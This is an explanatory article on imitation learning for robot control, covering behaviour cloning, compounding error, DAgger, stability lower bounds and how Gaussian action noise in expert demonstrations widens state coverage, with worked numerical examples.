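# Noisy expert demonstrations: how Gaussian action noise shapes what a learned model knows and where it can be trusted

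## Learning from demonstrations and why small errors grow

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recordings of an expert, a person or program that already has the skill. It suits tasks that people can demonstrate more easily than they can describe as rules, such as steering a car. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, gives the example of knowing how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

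*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) traces learning from demonstrations to Dean Pomerleau's 1989 work on autonomous driving. Pomerleau drove a vehicle, recorded coarse camera images paired with his steering angles, and trained a small neural network to predict the steering angle for a new image. Robotics still uses this method, with far larger networks and many more recordings. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as standard and as the source of today's general-purpose robot policies.

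### States, actions and policies

The terms are easiest to define using a single task. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) uses the racing game Super Tux Kart, in which a kart moves at constant speed around a track that floats in space. The kart can fall off at any point, and steering is the only control.

The *state* is the situation at one moment, including where the kart is, which way it points, and what lies ahead. The experiment used a screen image of 25 by 19 pixels to represent it. The *action* is the steering command, a number between −1 and 1, which the program updates five times a second. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and actions from expert driving. A *policy* is a rule that maps the current state to an action.

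*Behaviour cloning* is the simplest way to obtain a policy. It treats the recordings as a list of N examples, each with a state sᵢ and the action aᵢ that the expert chose there, and fits the policy π by ordinary supervised learning. A common measure of fit is the squared loss:

L(π) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

For the kart, this is the average squared difference between the policy's steering command and the expert's. Ross and colleagues used a very simple policy, a weighted sum of pixel values.

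The same recordings can also train a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and the action. Unlike a policy, which outputs what the expert would probably do, a dynamics model can predict the result of any action, including ones the expert would never choose. A program can therefore use it to compare several steering commands before issuing one. But if the expert drives every lap down the middle of the track, the recordings don't show what a sharp turn towards the edge does.

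### How one error leads to the next

Supervised learning normally assumes that the examples a model receives in use come from the same source as its training examples. This is often close to true for a program that labels photographs, and a wrong label on one photograph has no effect on the next. But when a model steers, each command helps determine the next image it receives.

Suppose a cloned policy matches the expert closely along the middle of the track. On one bend it steers a little too weakly, and the kart ends up slightly wide of the expert's line. The image on the screen now differs a little from everything in the recordings, since the expert never drove there. The policy has to extrapolate, so its error is probably larger than before. The larger error carries the kart further out, to images that resemble the recordings even less. A few steps later the kart reaches the edge, where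 the policy has no relevant training data, and falls off.

*Covariate shift* is the difference between the states in the training data and the states the learned policy reaches when it runs. *Compounding error* is the growth in error that results from this difference. Behaviour cloning minimises the average loss over the expert's states, but success depends on the loss over the policy's own states, which nobody can know before the policy exists. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists covariate shift among the main obstacles to deploying trustworthy cloned policies.

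Bagnell considers more ordinary reasons why the learned controller might drive the kart off the road. A linear predictor is adequate for this task, so the model is not too simple. Its error on held-out laps is close to its error on the training laps, so it has not just memorised its training data. The cloned policy falls off the track about three or four times a lap, and it still falls several times a lap however much expert driving is added to the training set. Ross and colleagues explain that the expert's laps are all very similar, so the hundredth lap adds almost nothing about how to get back from the edge.

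The same thing happened in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a near-optimal planning program. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the recordings never showed it pressed against one. The cloned policy sometimes ended up in that position and stayed stuck there.

*KlaskTron-IL*, a benchmark from November 2026, shows the pattern on a larger scale. It uses a game in which a player moves a peg around a board to hit a ball. *KlaskTron-IL* reports that as the training data grew from 80,000 to 5 million time steps, the cloned policy's R² on unseen expert states (the share of the variation in the expert's actions that it predicted) rose from 0.44 to 0.67, but the gap to the expert in actual play stayed flat. A good score on held-out expert data is therefore weak evidence that a policy will work in *closed loop*, where its own earlier actions help produce the states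 it reacts to.

### The quadratic bound and DAgger

How bad can this get? Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the classical answer. Take a task of T steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1, and a policy that picks the wrong action with probability ε on the states the expert visits. Then:

cost of policy ≤ cost of expert + T²ε

Until its first mistake, the policy stays on the expert's path, where it errs at rate ε, so the chance of at least one mistake in T steps is at most Tε. After a mistake, the policy may be somewhere the recordings never covered, and it could incur the full cost of 1 at every step, for a total of at most T. Multiplying these two bounds gives T²ε.

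With 100 steps (20 seconds of kart driving) and an error rate of one in a thousand, independent mistakes would add an average cost of 0.1, while the bound allows up to 10. Doubling the length of the task doubles the cost of independent mistakes and quadruples the bound. Ross and colleagues point to constructed problems in which the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

Their remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It starts with behaviour cloning on expert demonstrations. The cloned policy then drives, and for every state it reaches, the expert supplies the steering command he or she would have given. The computer stores this command as a label without executing it. Training starts again on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats with the new policy. If the policy tends to drift towards the edge of the track, the next training set will contain images from the edge, labelled with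 the expert's steering commands for getting back.

The guarantee for DAgger replaces T²ε with uTε, plus a constant. Here ε is the error of the best available policy on the states encountered across all training rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T, but if the expert cannot recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than T²ε.

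In the kart game, with one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, the policy trained with DAgger almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. The method is still in use. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies it to agents that run on language models. DAgger requires an expert who stays available through every round, and a half-trained policy has to be run on the real system. Adding noise to the expert's own actions is a way to record recoveries without either.

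### Stability, and why continuous actions are harder

The quadratic bound counts each action as right or wrong, which makes sense for a button press but not for a steering command. A policy that outputs 0.3127 where the expert chose 0.3126 is counted as wrong, though no driver would notice the difference. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a precise example. A learner that sees n exact samples of a function with slope at most 1 can get within about 1/n of it everywhere and still have zero probability of matching its exact value. In that case ε equals 1 and the bound T²ε is vacuous.

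With continuous actions, every step carries some small error, and its effect depends on how the system responds. A system is *stable* if a disturbance dies away. A hanging lamp is stable because, when pushed, it swings for a while and comes to rest where it was. A broom standing upright on a palm falls over unless the hand keeps correcting it, so it is unstable in *open loop*, without feedback, and stable in *closed loop* under a skilled hand.

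Simchowitz and colleagues use a strict version of this, exponential incremental input-to-state stability. If two copies of the system start a distance d apart and receive the same inputs, they must be no more than C·ρᵗ·d apart after t steps, where C is a constant and ρ is a number below 1. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, at most about 12 per cent of the gap remains after 20 steps. The effect of a difference in inputs at any one step must fade at the same rate.

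Simchowitz and colleagues proved that imitation can be unsafe even in a system as forgiving as that. They give two lower bounds, one for stable dynamics and one for dynamics that may be unstable, and most of the conditions apply to both. States and actions are continuous, and both the dynamics and the expert are deterministic. Both are also smooth, with limits on how steeply they change and how sharply they curve, and the expert's trajectories stay within a fixed range. The closed loop of expert and dynamics is exponentially stable. The learner receives n undisturbed expert demonstrations, does not know the dynamics, and cannot try anything out or ask the expert for more.

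In both cases some algorithm can imitate the expert well on the expert's own states, with an error of order εₙ that shrinks as n grows. The remaining conditions differ:

| | Stable dynamics | Possibly unstable dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics without the expert | Exponentially stable | No stability required |
| Learned policies that the bound covers | Those that use only the current state, have a smooth mean action (slope at most L, curvature at most M), and add either no randomness or randomness with the same distribution in every state | All policies, including abrupt, random and history-dependent ones |
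| Learning algorithms | Any that returns such a policy | Any |
| Extra cost when the policy runs, at least | A constant times the smaller of 1.05ᵀ·εₙ and 1/(ML²) | A constant times the smaller of 2ᵀ·εₙ and 1 |
| Restriction on size | None on T beyond two steps or more | T at most ½·e^(d/8), for a state with d dimensions |

The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200, and 2ᵀ passes a million at 20 steps. Both bounds hold even for methods that use the data more cleverly than behaviour cloning, such as offline reinforcement learning, which also learns from a fixed set of recordings.

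A system whose state is a single number x shows why small errors can grow. Its next state is either ρx + u or −ρx + u, where u is the action and ρ is now larger than 1. The learner knows ρ but not the sign. An expert who knows the sign cancels the first term, which brings x to zero in one step. From then on, the recordings contain only zeros, whichever sign is correct. Suppose the learner uses the policy u = kx and a small error moves x slightly off zero. Each step then multiplies the error by k + ρ under one sign and by k − ρ under the other. For any k, at least one of these factors has an absolute value of ρ or more, so the error grows exponentially under at least one sign.

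In one dimension, a policy with a memory could resolve the ambiguity by trying an action and watching which way x moves. This stops working when there are enough dimensions relative to the length of the task, which is why the table includes a condition on d. The proof for stable dynamics uses a pair of two-dimensional systems with the same ambiguity. Both would settle down if left alone, so doing nothing would be safe, but it would imitate the expert poorly. Any smooth policy that matches the expert along the one direction in the recordings makes one of the two systems unstable in the other direction. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained ordinary behaviour cloning on a system of this kind, its loss on held-out data fell during training while its error when running rose. Random actions did better than every policy they trained.

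These worst-case bounds guarantee that any given learning algorithm fails on at least one system in a purpose-built family, but not that it fails on every robot. Lazzati and colleagues also prove a 2ᵀ lower bound for policies that see only the current state, but note that the growth falls to roughly T² when each command directly sets the robot's position. Rounding actions to a grid seems to make the older theory applicable again, and *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) shows that the rounding error then grows only polynomially with T if the dynamics are stable and the policy meets a smoothness condition.

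Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, measured how small action errors develop on twelve simulated robot-arm tasks. He replayed recorded actions from many starting states, changed one action by about a trained policy's typical error, and tracked the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed runs. Clearly stable states, in which the gap at least halved, never made up more than 7 per cent of any task's sample. In the demonstrations for a simple lifting task, the gap at least doubled over 24 steps in 21 per cent of states and neither doubled nor halved in the other 79 per cent. Over 8 steps, it at least doubled in 70 per cent of states. Errors tended to grow quickly at first and then level off. Letting a cloned policy react at every step often stopped the growth but seldom shrank the gap. These tasks therefore did not show the sustained exponential growth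 described in the theorems, but small errors did not usually disappear by themselves either.

The two lower bounds also differ in how they can be avoided. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that when the dynamics are stable, it is enough to change the policy so that it commits to a sufficiently long sequence of actions at a time, a practice called action chunking. The system then absorbs the errors in between. When the dynamics may be unstable, no change to the policy or the training method is enough, and the data have to change. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain behaviour cloning avoids the exponential growth if the expert stabilises the system and the recorded states are spread out widely enough.

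### What else goes by the name of noise

Action noise is one way to spread the states out. The expert chooses an *intended action*, and the computer adds a random number to it, usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. The system carries out the sum, called the *executed action*. If the expert sets the joystick to 0.20 and the noise is −0.15, the kart receives 0.05 and runs wide, and the expert steers it back. The recording then contains a new state that the kart actually reached, along with the expert's competent response to it.

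A policy should learn from the intended action, 0.20, which the expert thought was right, but a dynamics model needs the executed action, 0.05, because that is what moved the kart.

Several other things are also called noise but have different effects. *Sensor noise* corrupts the measurement of the state. It makes the image grainy but doesn't change where the kart is, unless it misleads the driver. *Label errors* are wrong entries in the recording. The kart followed the correct command but the file contains a different number, so the data cover no new states and teach a wrong action in the old ones. In the example above, training a policy on 0.05 instead of 0.20 would turn action noise into a label error.

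Clumsy driving differs from action noise because the clumsiness is in the intended action. People easily confuse the two because an *unskilled expert* also reaches unusual states. A recording of a poor driver near the edge may contain a poor way of getting back, and behaviour cloning will copy it.

The last case is randomness within the policy itself. Many current robot controllers are *diffusion policies*, which start from random numbers and refine them over several steps into an action that suits the current state. This randomness is part of how the trained policy picks an action and is unrelated to how the demonstrations were collected. In his experiments with diffusion policies, Goyal ran each test twice, with and without a disturbed action, and gave the policy the same random numbers both times so that any difference between the runs came from the disturbance.

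### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model trained on demonstrations will be reliable in some states and not in others, and it would help to know which. Two kinds of uncertainty matter here. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of data. If you are waiting for a bus in an unfamiliar town and don't know the timetable, the bus might come in two minutes or in forty. A week of waiting at the same stop would remove most of that uncertainty, but the bus would still be a few minutes early or late because of traffic. This is *aleatoric uncertainty*, which comes from randomness in the outcomes themselves, so more waiting would not reduce it.

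Not knowing what happens to the kart near the edge of the track is epistemic uncertainty, which a few recordings from there would reduce. If patches of loose gravel threw the kart left or right at random, the scatter would be aleatoric, and more recordings would not narrow it. High epistemic uncertainty is therefore a reason to collect more data, or to avoid the region until someone has, while high aleatoric uncertainty calls for a wider margin.

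Adding noise to an expert's actions changes which states and actions the recordings cover. This affects what a model can learn and where its epistemic uncertainty is low. What do a policy and a dynamics model learn from noisy demonstrations that they could not have learned from clean ones, and for which states and actions can we trust the learned models?

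## How noise in the actions widens the range of states visited

Noise added to an action changes the next state, and the deviation lasts until the expert corrects it. The spread of the recorded states therefore depends on how the expert corrects deviations as well as on σ.

### A running example

Take a system whose state is a single number x, the deviation from where the expert wants the system to be. It could be the tilt of the broom balanced on a palm. At each step,

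next x = a·x + b·u + w

where u is the executed action and w is a natural disturbance, such as a draught, with standard deviation s = 0.05. Let a = 1.2 and b = 1. Without any action the tilt grows by 20 per cent a step, so the system is unstable in open loop. The expert's intended action is −0.7x. If the tilt is 1, the expert pushes by −0.7 and the next tilt is 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. The closed loop multiplies x by c = a − 0.7b = 0.5 at each step, so a tilt of 1 shrinks to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

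With action noise ε of standard deviation σ, the executed action becomes −0.7x + ε, and

next x = c·x + b·ε + w

Suppose the broom is upright and receives a single push of ε = 0.3, with no other disturbance. The tilt goes to 0.3, then 0.15, then 0.075, and the expert's intended actions at those tilts are −0.21, −0.105 and −0.0525. The demonstration therefore includes examples of how the expert recovers from a push.

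To find the long-run spread, let V be the variance of x once the recording has settled down. The three terms on the right are independent, so their variances add. The next x must also have variance V:

V = c²V + b²σ² + s²

V = (b²σ² + s²) / (1 − c²)

The square root of V is the standard deviation of the states, or their spread.

| Noise σ | Spread of states | Relative to no noise | Range holding 95% of states | Spread of intended actions |
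|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 | 1 | ±0.11 | 0.040 |
| 0.1 | 0.129 | 2.2 | ±0.25 | 0.090 |
| 0.3 | 0.351 | 6.1 | ±0.69 | 0.246 |

Without noise, a tilt of 0.3 is more than five standard deviations from the mean and practically never occurs, but action noise with σ = 0.3 makes it common. Noise no larger than the natural disturbance has much less effect. For example, σ = 0.05 raises the spread only from 0.058 to 0.082.

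The spread also builds up quickly. When the system starts at x = 0, the variance after t steps is V·(1 − c²ᵗ), which is 75 per cent of V after one step and 98 per cent after three. Even short demonstrations reach nearly the full width in this system.

For the same noise, the spread depends on how strongly the expert corrects the tilt. An expert who corrects gently, with −0.3x, has c = 0.9, so σ = 0.3 spreads the states to 0.70, twice as far as before. An expert who cancels the whole tilt in one step has c = 0, which gives a spread of 0.30. With no expert, purely random actions of the same size would spread x to about 18 after 20 steps, but the recording would contain no example of anyone bringing it back.

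Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, describe the same widening in robot demonstrations recorded with action noise. The recordings stay concentrated around the expert's path, unlike those from DAgger. Their analysis assumes that the noise doesn't change the expert's behavior, which they note may be false for people. A person who tenses up when the joystick seems to malfunction might correct harder, which would lower c and undo some of the widening.

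### Several dimensions and the controllability Gramian

A robot arm has many state variables, and motor noise affects some more than others. The same calculation applies, with matrices instead of numbers. Let x be a list of state variables and u a list of actions, with next x = Ax + Bu, and let the expert's action be Kx. The closed loop then multiplies the state by M = A + BK, which replaces c.

A push ε changes the next state by Bε. One step later that change has become MBε, then M²Bε, and so on. If the pushes are independent, with variance σ² in every action dimension, their contributions to the covariance of the state add up to σ²W, where

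W = BBᵀ + M·BBᵀ·Mᵀ + M²·BBᵀ·(M²)ᵀ + …

with one term for each step so far. (The covariance is a matrix that records how much each variable varies and how each pair varies together.) Control engineers call W the *controllability Gramian*. In the running example it is b²(1 + c² + c⁴ + …) = 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33, and σ²W is exactly the part of V that comes from the added noise.

Real robots are not linear, so Zhang and colleagues take the slopes of the dynamics and of the expert's policy at each point along a clean demonstration and use those as A, B and K. The Gramian then changes along the path, and the covariance around each point is approximately σ²W. They define σ slightly differently from above, as the radius of a ball from which they draw the noise to keep it bounded. Each of d action dimensions then has variance σ²/(d + 2).

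The Gramian W shows which directions the noise spreads the states in most. Suppose a system has two tilts, each with its own action, and the expert corrects one with c = 0.5 and the other with c = 0.9. The diagonal entries of W are then 1.33 and 5.26, so noise of σ = 0.3 gives the first tilt a standard deviation of about 0.35 and the second about 0.69.

If a cloned policy replaces the expert and pushes 0.01 too hard at every step, the deviation settles at 0.01/(1 − c), which is 0.02 in the first tilt and 0.10 in the second. The policy's errors build up more in the direction where the noise spread the states more, because both are unwanted additions to the action. Like the noise, the error enters the state through B, and M carries it forward as long as the policy is close enough to the expert for M to describe the new loop.

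Noise can affect a variable indirectly. Steering noise changes the kart's heading, which then changes its position on the track, so the recordings spread out in both. But noise doesn't affect some variables at all. Suppose a robot arm picks up a cup while a box stands at the back of the table. No motor command along this path moves the box, so its entries in the Gramian are zero, and scaling them by a larger σ adds no variation in the box's position.

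Neither action noise nor a cloned policy's mistakes can move the box, so the lack of variation in its position doesn't matter for compounding errors. It does matter if somebody puts the box in a different place before the robot starts. Only demonstrations with the box in different places would cover that case.

The Gramian can also miss states that noise can reach. It is computed from slopes along the clean path, and if the gripper passes two centimetres from a glass, a tiny change in the motor command has no effect on the glass. The glass is therefore out of reach according to the Gramian, although a large enough deviation in the gripper's path would knock it over. Such a collision violates Zhang and colleagues' assumption that the dynamics are smooth.

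### Persistence of excitation

Control engineers met a similar problem long before anyone added noise to demonstrations. Laskey and colleagues recount that engineers would fit a model to recorded data and optimise a controller for it, then find that the controlled system entered regions where it was unstable. To address this, engineers required the data to satisfy *persistence of excitation*, which roughly means that the inputs must vary enough to bring out every part of the system's behaviour.

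*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gives the modern definition of persistent excitation. A recorded sequence of N inputs is persistently exciting of order L if the matrix whose columns are all the windows of L consecutive inputs has linearly independent rows. For a single input, this means no fixed weighted sum of L consecutive inputs is zero in every window. A constant push of 0.2 is not persistently exciting of order 2, because the second input in each window minus the first is always zero. Independent Gaussian inputs meet the condition for any L, with probability 1, as long as N is at least 2L − 1.

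A linear system is *controllable* if some sequence of actions can bring it from any state to any other. If such a system has an n-dimensional state and its inputs are persistently exciting of order L + n, then a single undisturbed recording determines everything the system can do over L steps, because every possible sequence of inputs and outputs of that length is a weighted sum of L-step windows from the recording. This result is known as Willems' fundamental lemma.

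In a worked example by Schoellig and colleagues, a vehicle on flat ground needs at least 51 recorded steps to meet the condition. With far fewer, their controller cannot find a feasible plan. With 51, it performs as well as a controller that has the exact model, and longer recordings do not improve it. On bumpy ground with noisy measurements, the guarantee no longer applies, and some error remains even when the controller has more data.

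A clean demonstration can fail even a simple test of this kind. In the running example, every clean action is exactly −0.7 times the state, so the actions add no information to the states, and nobody could use the data to work out a and b separately. With action noise, the actions are no longer an exact multiple of the state.

Persistence of excitation is a yes-or-no condition on every direction, while the Gramian measures how strongly the noise excites each one. This difference affects what can be proved about imitation. Zhang and colleagues first derive a guarantee in the older style, which requires noise to reach every direction at every step. Its bound on the policy's error is inversely proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of W, which measures excitation in the least excited direction. If that eigenvalue is 0.01, the bound is a hundred times larger than if it were 1.

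They then show that imitation doesn't require this. In directions where noise barely moves the state, a policy's errors also barely build up, so a learner can safely ignore directions where the effect of noise falls below a certain threshold. Directions that noise can't reach at all need slightly more care in a nonlinear system, because curvature lets some error leak into them. But a deviation of size δ in the reachable directions leaks only about δ² into the others, so a deviation of 0.1 leaks about 0.01, times a constant. Zhang and colleagues prove that, even if the system isn't controllable, a policy's state stays within δ of the expert's if the policy matches the expert closely enough in the reachable directions, with a margin of order δ² in the rest.

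This qualifies an argument in *DART*, where Laskey and colleagues recommend Gaussian noise partly because it can expose the system to any disturbance with positive probability. That is true of disturbances to the action, but noise in every motor does not reach every state variable, because no motor command changes some of them, such as the position of the box at the back of the table.

Schoellig and colleagues point out that the older condition, persistence of excitation, is also sufficient but not necessary for designing a controller from data. Newer research examines which data are informative enough for a given purpose. Under one relaxation that suits demonstrations particularly well, several short recordings can satisfy the condition together even if none does alone. This helps when an unstable system makes long recordings inconvenient.

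### Thin tails

The formula for V describes the typical width of the data. With Gaussian noise, even the most extreme recorded states don't reach very far beyond that width. About 1 draw in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean, and about 1 in 1.7 million lies more than five away.

The largest of n independent Gaussian draws averages only about σ√(2 ln n), which is 3.7σ for a thousand draws and 5.3σ for a million. *Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) gives this formula as an upper bound on the average, and the true values are a little lower. Grossmann computed 3.24σ for a thousand draws, and a more refined formula in Nobel's notes gives about 4.9σ for a million. The bound also holds for dependent draws, such as successive states.

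In the running example with σ = 0.3, the states have a spread of 0.351. The largest x is therefore on average at most 1.31 in a thousand steps and at most 1.85 in a million. Recording a thousand times as many steps raises this bound by only about 41 per cent, while doubling σ to 0.6 nearly doubles it, to 2.6 for a thousand steps. Recording for longer with σ = 0.3 is unlikely to produce data at x = 2. Starting some demonstrations there would be much quicker.

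Actuator limits restrict how much noise can be applied. In *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2022) clipped the noise to between −1 and 1 and tried values of σ up to 1.7. At σ = 1.7, more than half of all Gaussian draws are clipped to one of the two limits, so the noise mostly switches between full force in one direction and full force in the other. Increasing σ further changes very little.

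In many dimensions, Gaussian noise also leaves the region near the mean thinly sampled. In one dimension, 68 per cent of draws fall within one standard deviation of the mean. In 20 dimensions, with the same spread in each, the typical distance from the mean is √20, or about 4.5 standard deviations, and fewer than one draw in a billion falls within one. A demonstration with noise at every step may therefore rarely pass close to the path the expert would have taken without noise. Zhang and colleagues warn that noisy demonstrations alone cover the expert's normal path poorly.

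The space around that path also becomes too large to fill as dimensions are added. One way to measure coverage is to divide the state space into cells and count how many contain data, but Hollenstein and colleagues note that the number of points needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten intervals per variable, six variables give a million cells. Noise thinly covers only a neighbourhood of the expert's path.

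### Noise that persists from one step to the next

So far each push has been independent of the last. Ten independent pushes, each of typical size σ, add up to about 3.2σ (σ times the square root of 10), because some go left and others right, so they partly cancel. Ten pushes of size σ in the same direction would add up to 10σ. Noise that keeps its sign for a while can therefore move the system further without being larger at any single step.

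To see how much further, let each ε in the running example be r = 0.9 times the previous ε plus some fresh noise, with the fresh part scaled so that the standard deviation of ε is still σ. The correlation between neighbouring steps is then 0.9. The state and the current push are no longer independent, since a push to the right now probably follows earlier pushes to the right, which have already moved x that way. Let G be the covariance between x and the current push. Writing both in terms of their values one step earlier gives

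G = r·c·G + r·b·σ²

so G = r·b·σ²/(1 − rc). The equation for the variance gains one extra term:

V = c²V + b²σ² + s² + 2bc·G

V = [b²σ²·(1 + rc)/(1 − rc) + s²] / (1 − c²)

With r = 0, this is the earlier formula. With r = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the factor (1 + rc)/(1 − rc) is 1.45/0.55, or 2.64, and its square root is 1.62. At σ = 0.3, the spread rises from 0.351 to 0.565, a factor of about 1.6.

This expert halves every deviation, so the effect of old pushes soon fades. Even perfectly constant pushes would therefore raise the factor only to 3, and the spread to about 1.7 times its original size. With the gentler expert (c = 0.9), noise with a correlation of 0.9 spreads the state about three times as far as independent noise does.

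A robot shows a similar effect when no expert corrects it. López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to... Red?*, drove a simulated arm with noise alone for 100 episodes of 50 steps. They compared "colours" of noise, which have the same size at each step but differ in how long their pushes persist. White noise is independent from step to step, pink noise is moderately correlated and red noise is strongly correlated. The gripper's greatest distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 cm with white noise, 47.0 cm with pink and 61.4 cm with red. The motion also became much smoother, and a measure of how abruptly the actions changed fell from 2.35 to 0.12. However, strongly correlated noise can drive a robot into the edges of its workspace and hold it there.

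Sometimes the data contain something useful only if the noise persists from one step to the next. Hollenstein and colleagues tested this on a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Independent Gaussian noise and correlated Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise earned almost the same score when they drove the car alone, −30.2 and −30.4. But when three standard learning algorithms used them to explore, learning failed with the Gaussian noise and succeeded with the correlated noise. Comparing the two types by σ alone is risky because σ means something different in each. With the settings in that experiment, Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise keeps 99.85 per cent of its value from one step to the next, and its standard deviation grows to about 1.8 times the σ in its formula if it runs for long enough without hitting the limits.

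These experiments come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards and no expert corrects the noise. Their findings about how noise moves a machine should carry over to demonstrations, but their findings about learning may not, and those are mixed anyway. Eberhard and Hollenstein (2023) found that pink noise did significantly better than white noise across a wide range of tasks. López and Cruz found that most coloured noises sped up learning on average over four robot tasks, though none produced a significantly better final policy than white noise. In most of the tasks Hollenstein and colleagues studied, wider coverage went with worse performance. Reaching more states is useful only if the learned policy will need to handle them.

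### How noise shifts the average path

In a linear system, noise widens the range of states visited but does not change their average. In the running example, the average of x is zero for every σ. Correlation in the noise does not change the average either. *Pink Noise LQR* shows that with a linear system and a given linear policy, the expected trajectory is the same for every colour of noise.

This changes when the dynamics are curved. Air resistance, for example, grows with the square of speed. A car that spends half its time at 20 metres per second and half at 30 has an average squared speed of 650, while a car at a steady 25 has 625. The first car meets more resistance on average, so random variation in the throttle lowers its average speed even if the variation averages to zero.

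Adding a small curved term to the running example makes the shift easy to calculate:

next x = 0.5x + 0.2x² + ε + w

Let m be the long-run average of x. Averaging both sides gives m = 0.5m + 0.2·(average of x²), so m is 0.4 times the average of x², or roughly 0.4V. This makes m about 0.001 without added noise, 0.007 with σ = 0.1 and 0.05 with σ = 0.3. Going from σ = 0.1 to σ = 0.3 multiplies the spread by 2.7 but m by more than seven.

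Zhang and colleagues prove a general version for smooth systems. If the noise is bounded and small enough, the noisy state differs from the linear prediction by at most a constant times σ². The constant grows with the curvature of the dynamics and of the expert's policy, and with the cube of 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the rate at which the closed loop shrinks deviations. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore makes this worst-case bound 125 times as large. Small noise still widens the range of states with relatively little shift, since halving σ halves the spread but cuts the shift to about a quarter.

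Recording more noisy demonstrations doesn't average out the shift, because they all share it. The shift can cause an error in a policy trained only on these demonstrations, which is one reason Zhang and colleagues leave some demonstrations free of noise.

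## What a cloned policy learns from noisy demonstrations

Noisy demonstrations show how the expert recovers from deviations, which clean ones don't, but they contain little data along the expert's normal path. Zhang and colleagues therefore train on a mixture of noisy and clean demonstrations. They prove that, under certain conditions, this keeps a cloned policy's errors from growing exponentially, even when the system is unstable in open loop.

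### The recipe

The method has three settings: the number of demonstrations n, the share α of them that stay free of noise, and the noise size σ. With 40 laps of the kart game and α = 0.5, it works as follows:

1. The expert drives 20 laps normally, and the computer records each state and steering command.
2. The expert drives another 20 laps. At each step the computer adds a fresh random number to the expert's command and sends the sum to the kart, but it records the command the expert intended.
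3. The computer pools all 40 laps and trains one policy on them by ordinary behaviour cloning.

The trained policy then drives without added noise. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as a simplified form of DART, which adjusts the noise over several rounds of recording and training.

The noise has to enter between the expert's command and the motors. This is easy if the expert is a program or uses a joystick, but it can't be done for existing recordings. For those, *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) proposes training a model on how observations and actions vary together in the demonstrations, then using it to generate new observation-action pairs. This saves the expert's time, though a model trained on clean recordings has little information about what to do far from the expert's path.

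### Why the recorded action matters

The balancing broom from the previous section shows what goes wrong if the computer stores the executed action instead of the intended one. The expert's action is −0.7x, where x is the tilt. Suppose the learner knows that the policy has the form u = kx and has to estimate the gain k from n recorded pairs of a tilt xᵢ and an action yᵢ. Minimising the squared loss gives

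k̂ = Σ xᵢyᵢ / Σ xᵢ²

Write each recorded action as yᵢ = −0.7xᵢ + eᵢ, where eᵢ is the label error, with standard deviation τ. Substituting this into the formula gives

k̂ + 0.7 = Σ xᵢeᵢ / Σ xᵢ²

If each label error is independent of the current tilt and of earlier label errors, the numerator has a standard deviation of τ√(nV), where V is the variance of the tilts. The denominator is close to nV. The typical error in the gain is therefore

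τ / (√n · √V)

or the label error divided by √n times the spread of the states.

If the recording contains the executed actions, the label error is the action noise, so τ = σ. The spread also depends on σ, and is about σ/√(1 − c²) once the noise is much larger than the natural disturbance. Dividing the label error by the spread and by √n therefore cancels σ and leaves √(1 − c²)/√n. With c = 0.5 and n = 400, this is 0.866/20, or 0.043, and adding more noise cannot reduce it.

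If the recording contains intended actions, τ no longer depends on σ. Let the joystick sensor have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The spread is 0.058 without noise, so the error in the gain is 0.02/(20 × 0.058), or 0.017. More noise increases the spread and leaves the numerator alone:

| Noise σ | Spread of states | Gain error, executed actions recorded | Gain error, intended actions recorded |
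|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| 0.1 | 0.129 | 0.039 | 0.008 |
| 0.3 | 0.351 | 0.043 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 1.156 | 0.043 | 0.001 |

At σ = 0.3, a learner trained on executed actions would need about 225 times as many steps as one trained on intended actions to reach the same accuracy (90,000 instead of 400).

None of these errors would topple the broom, because the loop stays stable as long as k is below −0.2. If the intended actions were recorded perfectly, one non-zero tilt would be enough to determine k exactly. The sensor error of 0.02 represents everything that keeps a real policy from fitting its data perfectly.

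The choice of label mattered much more in a harder task. Zhang and colleagues used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six motors that accept commands between −1 and 1. They recorded only noisy demonstrations, with σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, and trained one set of policies on executed actions and another on intended actions. At σ = 1, the noise typically shifted each motor's command by about 0.4. They described training on executed actions as "catastrophic", while training on intended actions improved performance. The networks went through the data 4,000 times, which gives a flexible model many chances to memorise the random part of each label. This may be why training on executed actions did so much more damage here than in the broom example, where the model has only one number to fit to all 400 points.

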